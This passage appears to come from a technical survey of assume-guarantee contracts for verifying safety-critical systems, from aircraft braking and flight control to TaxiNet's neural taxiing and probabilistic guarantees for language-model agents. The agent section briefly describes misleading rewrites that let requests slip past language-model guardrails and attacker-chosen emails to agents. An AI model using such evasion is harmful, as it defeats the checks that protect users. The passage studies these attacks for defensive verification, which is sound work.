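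These time savings are small, since checking the whole system took less than three minutes, and the reported times don't include writing more than a hundred contracts. The check that exposed the flaw in Arch2 took 583 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for the original contracts. Engineers benefit more from reusing contracts and models. Arch3 and Arch4, for example, share most of their parts, so analysing a new variant takes only moderate effort.

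### When parts break

The contracts describe parts that work, so Bozzano and colleagues used another tool, xSAP, to study faults. It adds failures, such as a valve stuck open, to the models and lists the minimal combinations that violate a guarantee. In Arch4, unwanted braking of wheel 1 can result from any of 9 single faults, 12 pairs or 2,596 triples, and its computed probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

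That is far above the one in a billion that the requirement allows, but the two figures aren't comparable because the model omits the conditions "undetected" and "during take-off", both of which make the event rarer. The study therefore doesn't show whether the design meets the original requirement. No single fault can cause the loss of all braking, and the computed probability of that loss is at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

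Contracts make this analysis faster. OCRA treats every violation of a part's contract as a possible fault and works out which combinations of violations could break the contract of the whole. This took a few minutes for all the top-level contracts, whereas some of xSAP's computations exceeded a ten-hour limit. But OCRA's method includes combinations that can't cause the failure, and Bozzano and colleagues call measuring this excess an open problem.

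### Four flight computers

Aircraft engineers often describe a system's architecture in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language. AGREE, a tool by Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, lets them attach contracts to the components in an AADL model. It translates the model into Lustre, a language for systems whose parts all run on one clock, and passes the result to a model checker.

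According to Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, AGREE proves that a part's assumption holds at time t from three sets of facts:

- the system's own assumptions up to time t;
- the guarantees of all parts up to time t − 1;
- the guarantees up to time t of the parts that come earlier in a fixed order.

AGREE then proves the system's guarantees from the system's assumptions and the guarantees of all the parts. The fixed order prevents the proofs of two parts from depending on each other at the same instant, much as the delays do in McMillan's rule for liveness. AGREE can therefore handle the two copying programs, as long as each contract assumes only that the other variable was 0 one step earlier.

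Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to the design of a flight control system for a NASA simulation of a transport aircraft. Four computers each send a signal to every actuator, and their combined effect moves a control surface, such as a rudder. One high-level requirement was that the aircraft must still handle to a certain standard after any single failure, but pilots rate handling subjectively. Backes and colleagues replaced this requirement with the precise property that the average of the four signals stays within fixed limits however many computers fail.

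When a computer fails, the others compensate by multiplying their signals by 4 divided by the number of working computers. If three are working, each may send up to 4/3 of the normal maximum. The failed one sends 0, so the average is at most (3 × 4/3) / 4 = 1 times the normal maximum. Each computer's contract therefore limits its signal to 1, 4/3, 2 or 4 times the normal maximum, depending on how many of the others work. (The article prints 3/4 instead of 4/3, which is inconsistent with these multipliers.) The proof about the whole system uses only these limits, so it doesn't depend on how a computer calculates its signal.

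On a laptop, AGREE proved the system's contract in 7 seconds and each computer's contract in 115. Most of the problems were in the requirements themselves:

- *A contradiction.* One requirement set a computer's gain to 0 when its actuator command had failed. Another set the gain to 1 when its data link had failed. Both failures can occur together, and then no gain is correct. The component has 17 requirements in English, according to *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015), and neither the engineers who wrote them nor those who formalised them had noticed. AGREE found the contradiction by checking whether any component could satisfy the contract.
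- *A missing case.* The rule for combining four sensor readings covered a spread above or below a tolerance but not a spread exactly equal to it.
- *A wrong requirement.* When two sensor readings disagreed, the design sometimes averaged one of them with a third source, while the requirement was to use only the third source. The experts decided that the design was right and changed the requirement.

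Backes and colleagues report that such changes to requirements were frequent. This weakens the proof as a check on the design, because a requirement rewritten to match a design can copy its mistakes. In these cases experts on the system made the decision, which reduces that risk.

### HACMS and the attackers

The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether proofs of this kind help against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that professional hackers first spent six weeks with the source code and documentation of each vehicle in the programme. They found serious weaknesses in all of them, and could take over a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The hackers spent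 another six weeks with the new version and couldn't break in.

The researchers had proved three properties of the new quadcopter:

- its software is memory safe, which rules out a common class of attacks;
- it drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated;
- the motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

Memory safety came mainly from Ivory and Tower, two languages that compile to memory-safe C, so it didn't depend on contracts. Tower also produces an AADL model of the architecture, and the team added AGREE contracts to it. The two message properties probably relied on this model, since a message passes through several components. Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) describes the architecture tools as tracing how data moves between components.

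The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. DARPA reports that the hackers got access to one partition of its software and couldn't break out of it, and that test pilots noticed no loss of performance. The isolation came mostly from seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers had proved that it keeps programs apart, rather than from contracts between components.

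The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. Someone can also still jam the radio, because the third property covers only messages that arrive. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins said that his team had proofs that its systems contain no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. This overstates the proofs, which cover specific properties under specific assumptions, but the failed attacks are independent evidence that the systems were much harder to break into.

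### A truck's fuel gauge

A fuel gauge that reads too high can leave a truck without engine power in traffic. Jonas Westman and Mattias Nyberg used the fuel level display of the Swedish truck maker Scania to study contracts for road vehicles. A sensor in the tank measures the level, which fluctuates as the fuel sloshes. A control computer combines this reading with the engine's fuel consumption and sends a steadier estimate to the instrument panel. The contracts might look like this, with figures invented for the example and given in percentage points of a full tank:

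| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Tank sensor | the supply voltage is normal | the reading is within 2 points of the true level, apart from sloshing |
| Software | the sensor keeps its guarantee, and the consumption figure is accurate | the estimate is within 4 points of the true level |
| Instrument panel | a new estimate arrives every second | the needle is within 1 point of the estimate |

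Together these keep the needle within 5 points of the true level, as long as the voltage, the consumption figure and the network meet the assumptions.

The software's guarantee is about the fuel level, but the software receives only an electrical signal and some network messages. Most contract theories limit a component's guarantee to what is visible at its interface. Westman and Nyberg extended the theory to allow guarantees about quantities beyond the interface, because safety requirements are usually about such quantities. A proof about the code can't establish that the signal matches the fuel level, so the contract has to assume it, and someone who knows the tank and the sensor has to show that the assumption holds. If Scania fitted a tank of a different shape, the same software could show the wrong level, much as the Ariane code failed on a new rocket.

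Verifying the C code itself is a separate step. Westman and Nyberg, with Dilian Gurov and Christian Lidström, reported in 2017 on verifying a safety-critical Scania module with VCC, which checks C programs against preconditions and postconditions. They concluded that tools would have to automate much of the work of writing specifications and annotations before the method could be used in normal development.

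### Parts built for an unknown vehicle

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, uses the term *safety element out of context* for a part that a supplier develops without knowing the vehicle. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, such as how quickly another system will react to an error signal, and develops the part to be safe under those assumptions. The manufacturer must then check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, someone has to change the part or the vehicle. The supplier's written assumptions are close to the declaration of limitations that the Ariane inquiry board wanted for every critical device.

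The method covers only the assumptions that the supplier thinks to write down. A typical car contains 30 to 100 small computers on connected networks. Fisher and colleagues recount how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that an attacker who reaches one of these networks can replace the software on every computer in the car. The two researchers could get in through the car's phone connection, its Bluetooth, or a song on a CD. If a supplier assumes that brake commands come only from the car's own working computers, these attacks make that assumption false. In 2015 two other researchers took control of a Jeep on a highway, and the manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles.

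### Who writes the assumptions and who checks them

In aviation, requirements mostly flow down from the aircraft manufacturer, which divides them among systems and components for suppliers to build. The manufacturer is responsible for integration, and the FAA reviews the design before it certifies the aircraft. Backes and colleagues wanted to use formal contracts in this process, first proving that the component requirements are enough to meet the system's requirements and then giving them to suppliers as specifications.

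Car and truck makers also pass requirements down to suppliers, but they buy many parts that suppliers have developed for several customers. The supplier writes the assumptions for those parts, and the vehicle maker has to show that they hold. In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own products, so no authority reviews that work before a vehicle goes on sale.

In both industries, most requirements are still written in English, and formalising them takes a lot of work. Backes and colleagues spent much of their effort on this, and had to redo many of their first attempts when they received descriptions of the interfaces. Some high-level requirements also depended on details of low-level components, which made them hard to split. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) mentions the same difficulty and recommends formalising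 requirements from the start of a project.

Existing products make this harder. The HACMS researchers could replace most of a quadcopter's software, but a manufacturer with a certified design can rarely do the same. Bozzano and colleagues say that when a check fails, tools should also explain better why the refinement doesn't hold. Cimatti and colleagues report that an industrial partner who tried OCRA on a satellite's guidance system was happy with its speed and with what its contracts could express, but that the trial also showed its counterexamples were hard to read.

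## An aircraft steered by a neural network that reads camera images

An engineer who knows a truck's tank can justify assuming that the sensor's signal matches the fuel level. A similar assumption is much harder to justify when the sensor is a camera and a neural network interprets the pictures. Boeing has an experimental system of this kind for steering aircraft along taxiways. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A controller steers by these two estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

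Boeing set two requirements, both of which are safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then leave the taxiway. It must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

### Why the contract can't start from the pixels

A contract for the camera and the network might assume that a picture shows an aircraft two metres left of the line and guarantee that the estimate is close to two metres. But nobody can state that assumption formally, because a picture for TaxiNet has 360 × 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and no known formula picks out the pictures that show an aircraft in that position. The same position looks different in sunshine, in rain, at dusk and through a dirty lens. Engineers train a network on labelled examples because they can't write such a formula.

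Verification tools for neural networks can prove narrower facts. A typical example is local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture changes the network's output. Such a proof covers only pictures almost identical to the original, so a proof for a daytime picture of a taxiway doesn't cover the same stretch at dusk. These tools also work only for networks of modest size.

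### Working out what the estimates must satisfy

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and the network unspecified. They compute the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the rest of the system safe. Their algorithm constructs this assumption directly, whereas L* would learn it through guesses. The method has four steps:

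1. Model the controller and the aircraft's movement as automata. The simplest version has three zones (left, centre and right), three headings (left, straight and right) and three commands (turn left, go straight and turn right).
2. Check the model with perfect estimates, to find any errors in the controller itself. The model checker found none.
3. Now let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. Mark every state that violates a requirement, and every state from which the aircraft would reach a violation before the next estimate could prevent it.
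4. Remove the marked states. The sequences of estimates that remain possible form the weakest assumption.

In the simplest version, the aircraft starts in the centre and can reach seven combinations of zone and heading. The model allows these commands in each:

| True position and heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|
| centre, straight | any |
| centre, left | straight or right |
| centre, right | straight or left |
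| left zone, straight | straight or right |
| left zone, left | right only |
| right zone, straight | straight or left |
| right zone, right | left only |

The table leads to requirements on the estimate made from each picture. For example, if the aircraft is in the right zone and heading right, the estimate must make the controller turn left. Three estimates do this: "right zone, heading right", "right zone, straight" and "centre, heading right". The last two are wrong but harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the camera and the network meet these requirements for every picture, the weakest assumption holds and the modelled aircraft is safe. Their industrial partner uses the requirements to help specify what the network must do.

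The assumptions are much smaller than the models they come from. With three zones, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 zones, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. A laptop computed this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

### Three ways to check the assumption

Engineers can test the assumption on labelled pictures, prove parts of it with the narrow methods above, or check it while the aircraft taxis.

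Testing can find violations but can't prove that there are none, and for TaxiNet it finds many. When the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and heading to the right, the network's estimate leads to the wrong command about 26% of the time, according to error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on Boeing's pictures. The network therefore doesn't satisfy the assumption, so the one-way rule can't prove this system safe.

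Local proofs can show that particular pictures, even with small changes to their pixels, never produce a forbidden estimate, but they don't cover pictures that nobody has collected.

During taxiing, the system can't check an assumption that mentions its true position, because it has only the network's estimates of that position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute another assumption that mentions only the estimates. They use it as a monitor, a small program that stops the system at the first estimate that violates the assumption. With this monitor, the modelled aircraft never violates either requirement, however bad the network is.

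This guarantee needs no data about pictures, but it depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. In the model, the starting position is known and every command has exactly one outcome, so the estimates and the controller's rules determine where the aircraft is. The monitor's seven states are the seven rows of the table above, and it follows the aircraft from row to row. If a gust of wind pushed a real aircraft sideways, the monitor would be in the wrong row and might allow a dangerous command. A model that included wind would need a stricter assumption, and possibly no assumption about the estimates alone would ensure safety.

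The monitor also stops the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability of a stop for two versions of the network. For both, it approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version. With the study's error rates, the probability is already about 8% after two steps. The model ends when the monitor stops the system, so the proof doesn't cover what a real aircraft does next.

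### Replacing the camera and the network with error rates

Because the network violates the assumption, the next question is how likely it is to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, answer it by replacing the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures from Boeing and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true value. These are the results for the heading:

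| True heading | Pictures | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the position, with five zones. The tables and the models of the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. PRISM, a model checker for such systems, computes the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. The size of the tables depends on the number of possible estimates, so the method works equally well for a network with billions of parameters.

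One can follow a single route by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and heads straight. With the published rates, the shortest way off the taxiway on the right is this:

1. With a probability of 26.6%, the controller turns right, mostly because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one. The aircraft is now right of the centre line and heading right.
2. With a probability of 19.9%, the controller goes straight instead of turning back. The aircraft moves into the outermost zone.
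3. With a probability of 17.2%, the controller goes straight again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying these gives 0.9%. The corresponding route on the left is more than a hundred times less likely, because the network rarely misjudges a left heading, so the network needs more training on pictures with a right heading.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on each picture. In earlier work they had extracted rules linking values inside the network to large errors. If a picture matches one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% passed. On these, the network classified the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the position 66% of the time, up from 62%. With the new rates, the probability of the route above falls to 0.4%.

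### What the error rates take for granted

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the conditions under which the camera takes pictures do not change over time, and that the 11,108 pictures are independent samples from those conditions. If the aircraft taxis at another airport or in snow, the computed probabilities may be wrong by any amount.

The Markov chain also assumes that the error in one picture doesn't depend on the error in the previous one. Pictures taken a moment apart usually have the same light and the same dirt on the lens, so real errors probably come in runs. This matters for safety because it takes several errors in a row for the aircraft to leave the taxiway. It also matters for the rejection rule, because the model gives every new picture the same 82.1% chance of passing, even though glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next.

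The model can also miss rare errors, because it treats any error that never occurred in the data as impossible. Only 398 pictures show the aircraft in the outermost zone on the left. An error that affects one such picture in 200 has about a 14% chance of being absent from all of them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the probabilities, to allow for chance variation in a limited sample. This calculation was much slower. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps, while the interval calculation couldn't get past a horizon of 4 in two hours, even without the transitions that never occurred in the data. The intervals can't correct for pictures that come from the wrong conditions.

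### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much lighting affects TaxiNet's accuracy. They divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each group. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network estimated a left heading for 621 dark pictures and a straight heading for only 499. For bright pictures, the numbers were 44 and 964.

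A *scenario* is a stretch of 20 steps under one condition. Watson and colleagues computed the highest probability of a violation over two scenarios in a row, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Lighting | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
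| one table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The last row is for light that changes at random at every step, which doesn't happen on any real taxiway. The figure in that row is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Like a contract, each scenario has an assumption about how likely the various positions are at the start and a guarantee about how likely they are at the end if nothing has gone wrong. If the guarantee of one scenario implies the assumption of the next, the probabilities of getting through them safely can be multiplied. This gives a limit on the risk of failure over any sequence of bright and dark scenarios, even if nobody knows the order in advance. For TaxiNet, the limit is 30.6% per scenario, or about 84% over five. The proof is sound, but a limit this high gives little assurance of safety. Results of this kind are more useful when the perception is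 better. Watson and colleagues proved that a simulated race car that navigates by laser scanner can drive any number of straight segments without an error.

They advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are very simplified. The method also needs an expert to list all the conditions and collect pictures for each. It still assumes that the pictures within each condition are representative. The dark pictures, for example, must represent all the dark taxiways the aircraft will use. The method also has no table for a condition that nobody listed.

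### Generated pictures and sets of estimates

Another approach is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates taxiway pictures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test problem of this kind. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that account for other differences between pictures. Its output goes straight into the steering network, so the combined network has four inputs instead of a whole picture. Verification tools have to prove that the combined network's steering stays close to a linear formula over a range of inputs.

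Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce for those inputs, far more than any test set contains. But someone still has to show, using data, that these pictures include what a real camera would record. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trains a world model for a similar purpose, evaluates its fidelity and uses it for verification. In its taxiing case, a smaller network called TinyTaxiNet has to keep an aircraft within 10 metres of a runway's centre line for 16 seconds.

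Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can also make the estimate itself more cautious by replacing a single value with a set of possible values. It uses labelled examples to choose the size of the set, so that the set contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This probability holds for new pictures only if they come from the same conditions as the examples. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a shield, a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions, and tests the combination on simulated taxiing.

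### The translation as an obligation of its own

TaxiNet outputs two numbers, but newer systems often translate sensor data into a description of objects and their relations, such as "pedestrian left of the car", which a planner then reasons about. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should treat this translation as a separate proof obligation, because a correctly formatted description can still be wrong about the world, and then every proof about the planner starts from a false premise. The translation therefore has to preserve whatever the later steps rely on, such as which object is which, where it is and how certain the estimate is.

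Zheng and colleagues also propose that the contract between perception and the planner should state the conditions under which the estimates are reliable, including light, sensor quality and delay. If these conditions fail, the perception component should report "unknown" instead of guessing, and a monitor would then hand control to a simpler, verified controller. They acknowledge that a system can't check every assumption while it runs. The assumption that current images resemble the test images is probably among the harder ones to check.

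Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't discharge this obligation for any system. In TaxiNet the translation has two stages. The network turns pixels into metres and degrees, and the model then sorts these numbers into zones. Engineers could easily verify the sorting with a proof assistant, because the numbers and the zones both have exact definitions. The network's stage has no definition of the correct answer for an arbitrary picture, so engineers can only check its estimates on pictures for which somebody has measured the true position.

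## A proposal to chain probabilistic guarantees for language-model agents

A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language, uses a language model to make a plan, and carries it out by calling other software or moving a robot. No formula picks out the plans that do what the user wants, just as none picks out the pictures that show an aircraft two metres left of a centre line. The model may also produce a different plan each time it receives the same instructions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore propose contracts that hold with a stated probability. They argue for an architecture and report no experiments.

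### Three layers for a care robot

The proposal's example is a robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have enough to drink, bring water if needed, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model writes a plan, which passes through three layers of checks. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

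| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | the request comes from an authorised person | the plan visits only permitted rooms and violates no policy | rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | the user layer's guarantee | the robot acts only in conditions its certificate covers | blocks room 15 during a clinical procedure |
| Functional | the operational layer's guarantee | no collisions, and contact forces stay within a limit | stops when a resident enters the corridor |

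Lower layers also send reports upwards. If someone has moved the furniture in room 18 and the robot can't reach the delivery point, the functional layer reports this, and the user layer can request a new plan.

The chain leaves some assumptions undischarged. The user layer checks the requester's permissions, but its guarantee does not apply if the requester is using a stolen password. The operational layer's guarantee is about the robot's actual surroundings, but the layer has only an estimate of them from the robot's sensors. Errors in that estimate lower the probability that the layer meets its guarantee.

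### Multiplying the probabilities

Let U, O and F be the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues count a run as safe if all three events occur. The chain rule of probability gives:

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If each factor is 0.99, the product is 0.970. The rule holds for any three events, whether or not they are independent.

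Often people know only the separate probabilities P(U), P(O) and P(F), for example because each layer's developers tested it alone. If all three are 0.99, each layer fails in 1% of runs. If the failures never coincide, 3% of runs are unsafe, and if they always coincide, 1% are, so the joint probability lies between 0.97 and 0.99. In general, it is at least the sum of the three probabilities minus 2, and at most the smallest of them.

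These figures are for one run of one plan, and an agent with a long task may pass through the layers many times. With 100 independent steps at 0.970 each, the probability that every step is safe is about 0.05. Raising it to 0.95 would require each layer to fail at most about once in 5,800 steps. Without independence, 0.05 is still a lower bound if each step is safe with a probability of at least 0.970 whenever all the earlier steps were safe. But if 0.970 is only the probability for each step on its own, the probability for all 100 steps can be anything from 0 to 0.97. It is 0.97 if the same 3% of tasks go wrong at every step, and 0 if every task goes wrong at some step.

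A probability of failure therefore means little without a number of steps or a period of time. Hampus and Nyberg point out that many safety specifications are meant to limit the probability of an event within a given time interval.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their formulas with separate probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. These alone guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.77. If the conditional probabilities are assumed to be 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional layer, the chain rule gives 0.857.

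The paper also gives a formula that adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Assuming 0.02 for each pair raises the figure from 0.77 to 0.83, which the paper calls a lower bound but is an upper bound. When all three layers fail, the formula subtracts the run three times and adds it back three times, so it counts the run as safe. The paper's exact formula corrects for this and gives 0.826, which is less than the supposed lower bound.

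The 0.826 also conflicts with the chain rule's 0.857, although both should be exact, because the inputs are inconsistent. If the user and operational layers fail together in 2% of runs, both succeed in 87%, so the operational layer's conditional probability is 0.87/0.95, or about 0.916, not 0.94. The chain rule still holds, but anyone who certified an agent with the mislabelled formula would overstate its safety.

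### The inputs that the previous layer lets through

The chain rule's factor for the operational layer must come from runs in which the user layer met its guarantee, and the factor for the functional layer from runs in which both other layers did. A success rate from separate tests can't replace these factors, because the earlier layers change which inputs the later layers receive.

Suppose the operational layer misjudges 0.1% of visits when the corridors are empty and 10% when they are crowded. On a test set with 9% crowded visits, it is right 99% of the time. In use, the user layer rejects most visits during rest periods, when the corridors are empty, and half of the remaining visits are in crowded corridors. The operational layer is then right only about 95% of the time, although nobody has changed it. With 0.99 for each of the other two layers, the product falls from 0.970 to 0.931.

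Filtering can also help, and Bensalem and colleagues assume it does when they raise the operational layer's figure from 0.90 to 0.94. They acknowledge that the effect depends on the deployment and that replacing the language model means measuring everything again. They call their numbers illustrative, and their starting figures come from other systems. The user layer's 0.95, for example, draws on one tool that achieved 90.1% "rule recall" on web tasks and another that prevented every hazardous action in tests with embodied agents. Neither result is the probability that this robot's plans are permissible.

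An older paper, *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008), builds this restriction into its definitions by including the probability distribution of certain inputs in the contract. A component satisfies the contract with level 0.9 if there is at least a 90% chance that those random inputs take values for which it keeps its guarantee whatever the other inputs do. If two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, their composition satisfies the composed contract with level β₁ × β₂.

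The theorem requires that the two components have separate random inputs, which it treats as independent, and that neither component produces a random input of the other. Otherwise Delahaye and Caillaud leave the composition undefined. The care robot fails the second condition if the operational layer's contract assumes a distribution of plans, because the user layer determines which plans arrive. Their remedy is to stop treating that input as random, but the operational layer would then have to keep its guarantee for every possible plan, even the hardest.

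Their theory also leaves out availability, the share of time a component works. Two components that each work 90% of the time may both be working only 80% of the time, so their separate availabilities don't determine their joint availability. *Probabilistic Contracts*, a later paper in the same line of work and one of Bensalem and colleagues' main sources, covers both availability and reliability. It reduces checking satisfaction and refinement to standard verification problems.

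### Choices that have no probability

An attacker can choose what an email to an agent says, and no test set shows how often the attacker will choose each text. Verification researchers call such choices *nondeterministic*. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) gives proof rules for systems that combine nondeterministic choice with chance. In its models, an imagined adversary who knows everything that has happened so far picks the next step, and chance decides the outcome. A system has a property with probability at least 0.98 if the property holds with at least that probability against every adversary.

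They extend the one-way rule as follows:

- Premise 1: M₁ satisfies A with a probability of at least p, against every adversary.
- Premise 2: against every adversary under which A has a probability of at least p, M₂ satisfies G with a probability of at least q.
- Conclusion: M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies G with a probability of at least q, against every adversary.

In their example, M₁ is a controller that should warn a device before shutting it down but omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device, M₂, always shuts down properly after a warning and fails 10% of the time without one. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown", which has probability 0.8, and let G be "the device never fails". G is violated only if the warning is missing and the device then fails, which has probability at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so G holds with probability at least 0.98.

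Premise 2 relates two overall probabilities and isn't about the conditional probability of G given A, which is 1 here. The chain rule gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 as the probability that both A and G hold, which leaves out runs in which the device shuts down properly without a warning. The bound for the three layers is conservative in the same way, since a run counts as unsafe once any layer breaks its guarantee, even if another layer prevents the harm.

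Nondeterministic choice makes premise 2 harder to check, because the adversary that is worst for A may not be the one that is worst for G. A tool has to search for a single adversary under which A has a probability of at least 0.8 and G fails with a probability above 0.02, rather than compute the two worst cases separately. Kwiatkowska and colleagues turn this search into a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The soundness proof also has to show that, for every adversary of the whole system, each component alone has an adversary that gives its behaviour the same probabilities.

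They tested the rules on a consensus algorithm, in which processes use random coin flips to reach agreement, and on Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device picks an unused network address. They used a 2 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory:

| Case | States of the whole system | Time, whole | Time, in parts | Error probability, whole | Error probability, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 processes | 150 million | 78,955 s | 376 s | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
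| Consensus, 3 processes, larger coin parameter | 2.03 billion | out of memory | 472 s | unknown | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 592 s | 108 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf with a time limit, 4 probes | 2.3 million | 128 s | 431 s | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

For consensus, splitting the proof gave the exact probabilities wherever a comparison was possible. For Zeroconf with eight probes, the bound was correct but nearly 10,000 times too high. With the time limit, splitting was also slower.

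People had to write the assumptions by hand until Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2010) automated this step in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) puts probabilities in the assumptions and guarantees of control systems. Most of these probabilities have no exact formula, so the paper uses conservative approximations that keep the result sound.

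An agent may face a real adversary rather than an imagined one. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models failed to detect 12% of requests outside their assigned domain, and 71% after the testers rewrote the requests to mislead them. The chain rule still holds under attack, but the factors measured on ordinary requests no longer apply. A guarantee that covers attackers must use the worst case of each factor over all the inputs they might choose.

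### Whether one layer could be enough

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that no single layer can make an agent safe, because the relevant information becomes available at different times. Two runs with the same plan can differ in whether room 15 is open, so a check of the plan alone can't tell them apart. Two runs with the same plan and the same initial surroundings can still differ in whether the robot later hits someone.

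From this they derive three requirements. The system must check permission before the robot observes or does anything, check the surroundings once the robot has observed them, and check the robot's movement while it happens. They prove that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either violates one of these requirements or hides the three stages inside one component.

The point about information is sound, so a filter on the model's text can't guarantee a clear corridor. But the theorem adds little to the requirements. A single program that runs all three checks at the right times counts as three hidden layers, so no working design could be a counterexample. The remaining reason to separate the layers is practical, since auditors can measure each layer's probability only if they can see where it begins and ends.

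The argument against merging the operational and functional layers is weaker. It depends on the verdict about the surroundings staying fixed once the robot starts to move, but Bensalem and colleagues' own operational layer keeps checking during execution. They also dismiss worst-case guarantees as too restrictive for practical use. The monitor for the taxiing aircraft gives this view some support, because it often stops the aircraft.

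As evidence, Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored lower for safe behaviour (30.4%) than for safe text (68.4%). The researchers say this fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since weak guardrails could produce the same pattern.

They also acknowledge that running three checks takes time, so they limit the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to wait for the results. They note too that a layer that blocks every action would pass certification but make the agent useless.

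### Three open problems

The probabilities are hard to estimate because standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, and each step of an agent depends on the earlier ones. Even if runs are independent, it takes about 300 without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a probability of success is at least 0.99. The target of one failure in 5,800 steps would take about 17,500 for each layer. Multiplying the estimates also increases the uncertainty. If each of the three factors is 0.99 give or take 0.01, the product can be anywhere from 0.94 to 1.

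If the same language model works in several layers, the layers' failures will tend to coincide. For given success rates of the individual layers, this makes it more likely that all of them succeed, because fewer runs contain a failure. Assuming independence therefore underestimates that probability. But coinciding failures are dangerous if one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

*Drift.* Even a slight violation of the assumption voids an ordinary contract, so Bensalem and colleagues want contracts whose guarantee weakens only in proportion to the violation. This requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another. Such measures exist for speeds and times but not for the meaning of a plan, where changing one word can turn a permitted visit into a forbidden one.

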